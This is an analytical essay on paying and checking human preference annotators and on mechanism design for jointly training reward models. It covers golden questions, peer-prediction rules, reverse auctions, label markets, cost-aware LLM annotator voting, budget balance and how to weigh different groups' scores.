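A golden question needs an answer that nearly everyone would accept. It also has to look like the rest of the job, or annotators will save their effort for the golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues pick candidates automatically by taking the comparisons an existing reward model is most confident about. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the reward model matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the comparisons in its most confident tenth. They suggest that people then review the candidates.

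The researchers also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each annotator picked the safer of two responses in nine comparisons, two of which decided a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the annotators, those two were real golden questions. The other half got the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which response to select. The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven comparisons.

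| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Real golden questions separated the two groups only slightly better than the instructed questions did. With seven comparisons, each correct answer is worth 14.3 points, so the advantage amounts to about 0.3 of an answer per person. The instructed questions may also have been a weak baseline, because the researchers assigned the "correct" response at random. In one published example, the instruction was to choose a reply that explains how to humiliate a former partner. A careful annotator who followed the task and chose the safer response would have failed that check.

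The experiment shows that golden questions help to identify careful annotators, but it can't show whether a bonus makes annotators more careful, because everybody could earn the bonus. A bonus that depends on only two questions is also a weak incentive. With the accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 used above, effort would raise the chance of getting both right from 0.36 to 0.81, so the bonus would have to be at least 2.22 times the cost of effort. A bonus of half the base pay would then motivate only annotators whose cost of effort is less than about 23% of the base pay.

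### Dismissal as a penalty

Liu, Cai and colleagues say that the current system relies on an honour code or on cumbersome expert checks. They quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, an annotation platform. The user complained about people who "tried to cheat and scam the system" and then lost their accounts and their pay. This is a single anonymous post, and neither of the two papers contains pay records from an annotation firm, so they cannot show how common bonuses are.

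The post describes a different contract from the ones in the theorems. A platform that removes annotators who fail a check doesn't need to pay a bonus, because they stand to lose all future work. If that work is worth $100 more to an annotator than the next best option, the threat of removal has the same effect as a $100 bonus.

Dismissing annotators after one failed test also removes careful ones. In the example with ten golden questions, a careful annotator fails 7% of the time. If the platform runs the test every week and dismisses anyone who fails, about half of its careful annotators will be gone after ten weeks. Nearly all the careless ones will be gone after two, so a platform could look at several weeks of results before removing anyone.

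### Paying by other people's answers

For most preference questions, the provider has no known answer to compare reports with. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that instead pay an annotator according to a statistical relation between their report and the reports of others. Jiang and colleagues use a score of this kind to decide which websites enter a summary.

Paying annotators whenever two of them agree creates bad incentives. An annotator who prefers B but expects most people to prefer A can expect to earn more by reporting A. Annotators could also all pick the first response on the screen and collect full pay without reading anything.

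Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a payment rule for comparisons that removes the reward for picking the first response. Given three responses, A, B and C, one annotator compares A with B, a second compares A with C, and a third compares B with C. If the first annotator says that A is better than B, they gain one unit of money if the second says A beats C, and lose one unit if the third says B beats C. If the first annotator says that B is better, they instead lose one unit if the second says A beats C, and gain one unit if the third says B beats C.

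The rule relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which here means that if most people prefer A to B, then A beats any third response at least as often as B does. The Bradley-Terry curve has this property. If A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, A beats C 73% of the time and B beats C 62% of the time. An annotator who reports that A is better than B then earns 0.11 units on average, and one who reports that B is better loses the same amount.

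The argument requires that the annotator doesn't know these percentages and starts with no idea which response is more popular. A preference for A is then evidence that A is more popular, and so that A will do better against C. If the others answer honestly, the first annotator expects to earn less by answering dishonestly. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium in which all annotators follow the same strategy pays more.

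This guarantee is weaker than truthfulness, because honesty is an annotator's best strategy only if the others are honest too. If all annotators pick whichever response appears first on the screen, and the order is random, their gains and losses cancel and they earn nothing on average. But if they all report the opposite of what they prefer, they earn the same as they would by being honest.

The incentive to read carefully can also be very small. In the example, someone who reads A and B prefers A 62% of the time and earns 0.027 units on average, while someone who flips a coin earns zero. To make careful reading worthwhile, one unit would have to be worth about 38 times as much as the effort of a careful comparison. If that effort is worth five cents, an annotator could gain or lose nearly two dollars on a single answer. Clearer preferences would reduce the amount at stake, as they do with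 expert checks.

Minority preferences cause a more serious problem. Suppose an annotator prefers B, a blunt medical warning, but knows from experience that most annotators prefer the gentler A. That annotator expects to lose 0.11 units by reporting honestly and to gain 0.11 by reporting A. An annotator who reports honestly anyway earns less than the majority for work of the same quality. To learn what different groups prefer, a provider would have to apply the rule within each group, which requires knowing which group each annotator belongs to. Chen, Feng and Yu tested their rule on existing datasets, whose annotators were not paid this way.

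Ordinary users could replace some paid annotators, and they know best what they wanted from their prompts. But nobody pays them to be careful, and the provider can't plant golden questions in their conversations or ask them to label the same responses twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) suggests showing users two responses from different models, one of which is known to be better on average. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time and inattentive users choose at random, a user who prefers it 54% of the time is probably attentive only a fifth of the time. The provider can estimate how often each user is attentive and drop the labels of those who score badly.

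Cai and Li report that training on the filtered labels gave better models. But their filter has the same difficulty as peer prediction. It cannot distinguish an attentive user who likes the weaker model's style from one who clicks at random. The method also requires knowing how often attentive users prefer the stronger model. If users are always attentive and prefer the stronger model 60% of the time, they produce the same data as users who are attentive a fifth of the time, always prefer it when attentive, and otherwise click at random.

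### Finding out what annotators would accept

None of these rules reveals the lowest wage an annotator would accept. A provider can find out by running a reverse Vickrey auction. Suppose three equally good annotators ask for $4, $6 and $9, and the provider needs two. It hires the two cheapest and pays each of them $9, the lowest ask it rejected.

An annotator's ask determines only whether the provider hires them. The annotator who needs $6 could ask for $8 and would still receive $9, but asking for $10 would lose them the job and a $3 profit. The annotator who needs $9 could get hired by asking for $5, but the lowest rejected ask would then be $6, so they would be paid $3 less than they need. Each annotator therefore does best by asking for the minimum they would accept. The provider pays $18 for work that the two hired annotators would have done for $10, and the extra $8 is the cost of getting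 honest asks.

Annotators are seldom equally good, and an auction on price alone may pick the most careless. If the provider can measure quality, it can rank annotators by the value of their work minus the price they ask. Suppose the three annotators ask $4, $6 and $9 for work worth $10, $15 and $20. The differences are $6, $9 and $11, so the provider now hires the second and third. It pays each the most they could have asked before their difference fell below the first annotator's $6, which is $9 for the second and $14 for the third. The provider has to measure quality through checks, because annotators who could report their own quality would all say it was high.

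An auction settles the price before the work starts, so it gives annotators no reason to do the work well. The provider can add a golden-question bonus, and annotators will lower their bids to account for it. With a bonus of $14 and an effort cost of $10, an annotator who works carefully earns a bonus that exceeds the effort cost by about $3 on average, so one who needed $6 without the bonus would ask for about $3.

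A fixed budget may be too small for these payments. With $15, the provider in the first example could cover the asks of $4 and $6 but not the two payments of $9. It can instead find the largest number of annotators who would all accept an equal share of the budget. Three shares of $5 are too small for two of the annotators, but two shares of $7.50 are enough for the cheapest two. The provider pays each of them $7.50 (or the next ask, if that is lower), and again neither can raise the payment by asking for more.

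### Buying the most useful labels

A provider with a limited budget also has to decide which questions are worth paying for. *How to Purchase Labels?* (Huang and Pinson, 2025) combines this decision with pricing. In the paper, a buyer wants to fit a prediction model and knows the features of many cases, such as the size and location of houses, but not the labels, such as sale prices. Each seller owns one label and won't sell it for less than a minimum price. The buyer has a budget and a target for improving the model, and values each unit of improvement at a fixed amount.

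The buyer uses active learning to pick cases one at a time, each time choosing the one that looks most informative. One version picks the case where the model's prediction is least certain. The other trains several models on random resamples of the data and picks the case where their predictions differ most. The buyer uses a label only if the improvement from it is worth at least the seller's price.

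Huang and Pinson compare two ways to set the payment. The seller receives the full value of the improvement under buyer-centred pricing and the minimum price under seller-centred pricing. The table shows the results for house sales in New Taipei City, where the buyer wanted to reduce the uncertainty of the model's estimates by 20% on a budget of £15.

| How the buyer picks labels | Labels bought | Cost, buyer-centred | Cost, seller-centred |
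| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least certain prediction | 11 | £10.56 | £4.56 |
| Most disagreement between models | 10 | £10.08 | £3.89 |
| At random | 20 | £9.98 | £10.08 |
| Cheapest first | 30 | £10.31 | £7.96 |

Active learning needed about half as many labels as random selection, but this saved money only when sellers accepted their minimum price. Under buyer-centred pricing it saved nothing, because the buyer pays for improvement and every method delivered about the same improvement.

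In the second test, on the energy use of a university building, every label cost £30 under seller-centred pricing, so the £1,200 budget bought 40 labels whatever the method. This time random picking did best, reducing the prediction error by 12.7%, compared with 11.1% and 11.4% for the two active-learning methods. Huang and Pinson conclude that active learning outperforms random picking under both kinds of pricing, but their figures for this case contradict that.

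Huang and Pinson also simulated the sellers, generating minimum prices for the houses from their distance to a railway station and setting a single price for the energy data. Their market takes these prices as given, unlike the reverse auction, which elicits them. They argue that real sellers would report honestly because a higher ask makes a sale less likely, but under seller-centred pricing a seller who needs £4 and asks for £4 makes no profit, so any higher ask with some chance of success is better. Under buyer-centred pricing the seller's ask doesn't affect the payment, but the buyer gains by understating what an improvement is worth. The buyer also sees each label before paying and calculates the improvement alone, so a dishonest buyer could take a label and declare it useless.

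Active learning for preference data would send annotators the comparisons on which the reward model's predictions are least certain. These are often close calls, where expert checks reveal the least. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using the comparisons with the most certain predictions as golden questions. An annotator who gets fifty hard comparisons and ten easy ones will soon notice that the easy ones determine the bonus.

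### Choosing automated annotators

Language models now do some of this labelling. Their operators publish a price per token, which makes the price problem easy, but the provider still doesn't know which models are accurate on its own data. *Cost-Aware LLM-Based Online Dataset Annotation* (Elumar, Tekin and Yağan, 2025) presents CaMVo, a method that learns this while it labels, without any known correct labels.

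For each item, CaMVo estimates a cautious lower limit on each model's chance of labeling it correctly, based on how the model did on similar items. It then finds the cheapest set of models whose weighted vote should reach a confidence level the user chose, and queries only those. If no set qualifies, it queries all the models. Afterwards it marks each model as right or wrong according to whether it agreed with the vote, and updates its estimates.

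Elumar and colleagues tested it with seven models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Costs are in dollars per million input tokens.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All seven models vote | 88.18% | $9.14 |
| CaMVo, confidence level 0.965 | 88.27% | $5.66 |
| CaMVo, confidence level 0.95 | 86.82% | $2.76 |
| CaMVo, confidence level 0.90 | 84.88% | $1.19 |
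| Best single model (o3-mini) | 85.92% | $1.10 |

CaMVo matched the full vote for 38% less money. At the low-cost end, however, a provider would have done better with o3-mini alone, if it had known in advance that o3-mini was the best model. Testing the models on a few hundred questions with known answers would probably have shown this. All these models are old by October 2026, and their prices and ranking no longer matter much, but any such method still has to compare well with a single good model.

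CaMVo does worse in that comparison on an easier task, deciding whether film reviews are positive or negative. It reached 95.45% accuracy for less than half the cost of a full vote. The full vote reached 95.62%, slightly below the 95.68% of GPT-4o alone, so voting gained nothing. Elumar and colleagues trace this to their assumption that models make independent errors. Three independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the provider gains nothing by paying for the second and third annotators.

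The researchers measured accuracy against both tests' correct answers, which were not available to CaMVo. On questions of taste, a model's agreement with the vote shows only that it resembles the other models. CaMVo would steadily give less weight to a model that reflected a minority's preferences well, and would soon stop using that model if it were also expensive.

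## Does the mechanism leave the groups better off?

Not always. In the running example, honest groups end up with utilities of 0.707 and 0.670. If the provider had left the initial model alone, they would have had 0.75 and 0.70 for free. (The calculations with the running example in this section do not come from the papers.)

The training rule guarantees only that regularised welfare never falls below its value for the initial model. Here regularised welfare rises from 1.450 to 1.451, and the sum of the two groups' valuations rises from 1.450 to 1.452. But after payments, the groups' total falls from 1.450 to 1.377, because they pay 0.075 for an improvement worth only 0.0025 to them. A model that always answered B would have a higher sum of valuations, 1.5, but its regularised welfare would be only 0.807.

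Groups that agree do better. If both scored A at 1 and B at 0.5, joint training would leave each with 0.839 after paying, compared with 0.75 under the initial model.

### What happens if a group stays out

The mechanism is still individually rational in the running example, because that condition compares a group's utility with zero. Comparing with zero suits markets in which people who don't participate get nothing. For example, *Almost Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Scalar Bids* (2016), which is about dividing a good among bidders, sets the payoff from not participating at 0. A language model is different because the initial model exists before any group reports.

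Zero is also an arbitrary benchmark for reward scores, because comparisons between responses do not determine the scores' absolute level. If we subtracted 1 from both of group 1's scores, the trained model and the payment would stay the same, but the group's utility would drop from 0.707 to −0.293. Its loss relative to the initial model would still be 0.043.

A group can fall back on the initial model if its weights are public, as Llama-2's are, or if the provider sells it alongside the trained version. The group has no such fallback if the provider offers only one model and another group is going to have that model trained anyway. The next table covers the case without a fallback, where a group that stays out pays nothing but has to use whatever model results. Group 1's utility is listed first.

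| | Group 2 takes part | Group 2 stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 takes part | 0.707, 0.670 | 0.781, 0.627 |
| Group 1 stays out | 0.677, 0.744 | 0.750, 0.700 |

The groups face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by taking part whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. They join to defend themselves against each other, so their willingness to sign up doesn't show that the mechanism benefits them. If each hospital could keep its own copy of the initial model, both would turn down the joint contract.

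### Where the money goes

The payment formula does not include the cost of training, although Sun and colleagues describe the payments as a way for groups to share that cost. The groups in the running example would pay 0.075 in total however much the provider spent on training. If no group's report changed the model, they would pay nothing, and the provider would have to cover its costs with a flat fee.

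When the provider is a company, the payments are its revenue, so they are a loss to the groups but not to the groups and the company combined. The problem is harder if the hospitals own the provider jointly and expect to get the surplus back, because a refund can restore the incentive to lie.

Suppose the provider splits the 0.075 equally between the two groups. If both report honestly, group 1 ends up with 0.745. If group 1 reports (1, 0) instead of (1, 0.5), it ends up with 0.758. Group 1 now gets back half of its own payment, so exaggerating costs it half as much. Its false report also changes what group 2 pays, and group 1 gets half of that too.

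To keep the groups honest, the provider has to calculate each group's refund without using that group's own report. Such refunds can't return exactly the amount collected in every case. The payments would total 0.043 if only group 1 reported no preference, 0.030 if only group 2 did, and zero if both did. For the budget to balance in all three cases, the refunds under honest reports would have to total 0.043 + 0.030 = 0.073, but honest groups pay 0.075.

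This is an instance of a general result. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) credits Green and Laffont (1979) with first showing that a mechanism cannot at once be truthful, choose the outcome with the highest total valuation, and balance its budget. The result holds when participants can have a wide enough range of preferences, and particularly for public goods, which everyone shares.

### Returning part of the money

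Refunds that large would sometimes exceed the payments, even though the mismatch is only 0.002. For example, if both groups preferred A by 0.5, the provider would collect 0.053 and owe 0.061. To avoid ever running a deficit, the provider has to refund less.

*Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) describes one such rule, the Bailey-Cavallo rebate. For each participant, the provider works out the smallest total it could have collected over all the reports that participant might have made, with the other reports held fixed. It then pays the participant that amount divided by the number of participants. A participant's own report doesn't affect its rebate, and the rebates can never add up to more than the payments. In the running example, the smallest totals are 0.043 for group 1 and 0.030 for group 2, so the rebates are 0.021 and 0.015, which together return about half the money.

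Several attempts to find the best possible rebates for shared projects had less success than similar work on other allocation problems, according to *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks* (2022). *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (2026) examines whether rebates can guarantee a share of the best possible welfare that approaches 100% as the number of participants grows, and its title implies that they can. However, that work concerns a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to build a bridge, and a guarantee for large numbers of participants would be of little use to a handful of hospitals sharing a model.

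The alternative is to balance the budget exactly and accept a worse outcome. In *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, Nath and Sandholm (2016) prove that a truthful, deterministic mechanism that treats all outcomes alike can balance its budget only if it ignores at least one participant's preferences. That participant, called the sink, receives what the others pay. Regularised welfare favours models close to the initial one, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but a provider can still use a sink.

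| Arrangement | Group 1 keeps | Group 2 keeps | Total kept | Regularised welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial model, no payments | 0.750 | 0.700 | 1.450 | 1.450 |
| Joint training, externality payments | 0.707 | 0.670 | 1.377 | 1.451 |
| Joint training, payments and rebates | 0.728 | 0.685 | 1.414 | 1.451 |
| Group 1 is the sink | 0.720 | 0.744 | 1.465 | 1.422 |
| Group 2 is the sink | 0.781 | 0.657 | 1.438 | 1.407 |

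None of these arrangements leaves both groups better off than the initial model does. The groups keep the most in total when the provider ignores group 1 and gives it group 2's payment, although regularised welfare is then lower than without training.

With only two groups, making one a sink means ignoring half of the participants. Nath and Sandholm show that the worst-case loss per participant shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of participants. In tests on real data from two applications, the loss from a simple randomised version was 5 to 100 times smaller than the worst case.

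Nath and Sandholm also mention an older solution, which requires everyone to know how likely each kind of preference is. The mechanism can then balance its budget and choose the best outcome, and honest reporting is the best strategy on average. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* notes that some participants may expect to do better by staying out of such a mechanism. A provider selling the first contract of its kind would also struggle to estimate how likely each kind of hospital is.

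### Can groups' scores be added together?

All these totals assume that a point of score means the same thing for every group. The usual argument for adding utilities is Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which Wojtowicz and colleagues cite. It shows that if society's preferences over risky prospects follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is, then society's preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem does not determine the weights. Doubling a group's scores and halving its weight leaves the sum unchanged, so someone still has to decide what one point is worth in each group.

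Sun and colleagues decide this by normalising the scores, and the choice of method can matter a great deal. Suppose a prompt has ten responses that are equally likely at first. One group wants only response A, and an equally large group is happy with any of the other nine. If each group's highest score must be 1, the summed scores are all equal and A keeps its probability of 0.10. If each group's scores must sum to 1, the second group, which is easier to please, loses influence because it can give each of its nine favourites only 1/9, and the probability of A rises to 0.21.

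In their Llama-2 experiments, Sun and colleagues instead rescaled each reward so that its lowest value was 0 and its highest was 1. This gives equal influence to a group that barely cares and one that cares a lot. If group 1 in the running example scored A at 1 and B at 0.99, the trained probability of A would be 0.357. After rescaling both groups' scores, it would be 0.5.

Collecting more comparisons would not settle the question, because the fitted gap between two scores reflects only how reliably people pick one response over the other. People who hardly care may always pick the shorter reply, and so show a larger gap than people who care deeply but are torn. Careless labeling also shrinks the gap, just as a weaker preference would. If a group prefers A by 1 but a fifth of its labels are random, the fitted gap drops to 0.78.

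Another problem with paying in money is that money is worth more to some groups than to others. The proof of truthfulness assumes that each group would pay one unit of money for one extra point per member. Suppose that group 1 is a clinic with a tight budget and would pay only half a unit. Its best report is then (1, 0.75), although its true scores are (1, 0.5), and the probability of A is 0.413 instead of 0.475. If group 1 were rich enough to pay two units per point, its best report would be (1, 0), and the probability would be 0.599. The group's opinion of the two responses is the same in all three cases, but the probability of A rises as the group gets richer.

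### Large groups or the worst-off

Sun and colleagues weight groups by size for fairness, so every member counts equally. But a small group can lose nearly all its influence. If group 1 has nine members and group 2 has one, the model answers A with probability 0.980. Each member of group 1 then has a valuation of 0.990, while the member of group 2 has 0.412, barely above the 0.4 they would get if the model always answered A.

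A provider could instead maximise the lowest valuation. If we ignore the penalty, the provider would set the probability of A to 0.455, giving all ten people a valuation of 0.727. The person in group 2 gains 0.315, while the other nine lose 0.263 each. Someone who thinks a medical assistant should be safe for every hospital might accept this trade, but someone who judges by the number of patients affected probably wouldn't. The externality payment also can't be used with this objective, because the lowest valuation is not a sum of separate contributions from each group.

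Protecting the worst-off group requires even stronger assumptions about the scores than adding them does. Ranking responses by their total score depends only on the gaps between each group's scores, but finding the lowest valuation requires comparing the groups' score levels. If we add 0.5 to both of group 1's scores, the ranking by total score stays the same. But group 2 is now never better off than group 1, so a provider protecting the worst-off group would always answer B.

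Wojtowicz and colleagues propose minimum welfare levels that avoid this problem by measuring each person's gain or loss against a model that picks responses at random. The best model under these minimums maximises a weighted sum, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below their minimum. The result still depends on the scale of each person's gains.

In their data on language model responses, ordinary RLHF and the rule that maximised total welfare both left some people worse off than random picks would. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and the loss came from protecting a small number of people. In the running example, the initial model picks at random. A floor of zero would therefore rule out any change, because group 1 needs the probability of A to be at least 0.5 and group 2 needs it to be at most 0.5.

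### Do reward models measure preferences?

Even a fair way of adding scores is of little use if the scores do not reflect what people want. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether they do by looking for annotators who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. They used PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, both on scales of about 100 points. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points.

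By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem, because more than half of its pairs were requests that the researchers judged to differ in harmfulness. Among the pairs they considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

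The researchers then compared the more consistent half of annotators with the less consistent half. They measured consistency here by how much a person's ratings varied within one theme, such as privacy, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. This gap is the source of the 13-point shift that the researchers attribute to filtering in the paper's summary. But if the two halves contribute equally, removing one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

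The 18.6% figure for flipped majority verdicts comes from simulated panels of five annotators. The appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators could serve, and 11 when only the less consistent half could. It does not explain how these counts produce 18.6%.

The filter may also remove the wrong people. A careful annotator who rates a mild privacy question at 10 and a serious one at 90 could look inconsistent because their ratings vary a lot within that theme. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They studied ratings on a scale, while most reward models learn from comparisons, which people find easier. They accept that many comparisons reflect stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better.

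### Noise and bias

The noise theorem covers only errors that arise after a group has reported. When those errors stay within a known bound, the theorem limits what a group can gain by lying, so a provider might tolerate them. But if the wording of the questions skews the reports, the provider can process them perfectly and still train the wrong model.

Collecting more labels reduces error only if the annotators' individual errors cancel out. PluriHarms includes pairs of requests that the researchers judged to be equivalent. In one pair, about reverse-engineering software, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points between the two requests, but the average ratings were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. In another pair, about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% changed their rating by that much, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More annotators would not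 close that gap, because the difference in wording moved many ratings in the same direction.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions could have a similar effect, because sustained stress may shift annotators' judgements. If the shifts are independent and average out to zero, they act like ordinary noise, but if stress persistently pushes judgements one way, averaging does not remove the bias. For example, with 1,000 annotators whose random errors are typically 20 points, those errors put the average off by about 0.6 points, while a shared bias of 5 points still shifts it by 5. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no evidence yet that such a bias exists.

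Shared bias is also hard to detect. Asking the same question twice won't reveal it if it affects both answers equally. Even a modest bias could outweigh the benefits of training. By the same argument as for the noise theorem, a bias that shifts scores by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 could lower regularised welfare by as much as 0.1 per member. In the running example, even a model trained for group 2 alone would raise that group's valuation by only 0.087.

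### People who are not in any group

A hospital's patients read the assistant's answers, but they report nothing unless the hospital reports on their behalf. The externality payment covers only departures from the initial model and harm to the other groups.

Suppose that ten patients, who are not one of the groups, would score A at 1 and B at 0.8. Including them as a group would raise the probability of A from 0.475 to 0.870 and their total valuation by 0.79. Because they are not included, no group pays for their loss, and regularised welfare does not count it. The penalty protects them only to the extent that the initial model already suits them.

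Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly point out that in ordinary RLHF, a provider already decides whose preferences count when it chooses its annotators. They do not say who should make that choice. A provider could add a group to represent patients, but someone would have to write its report and pay its bill.
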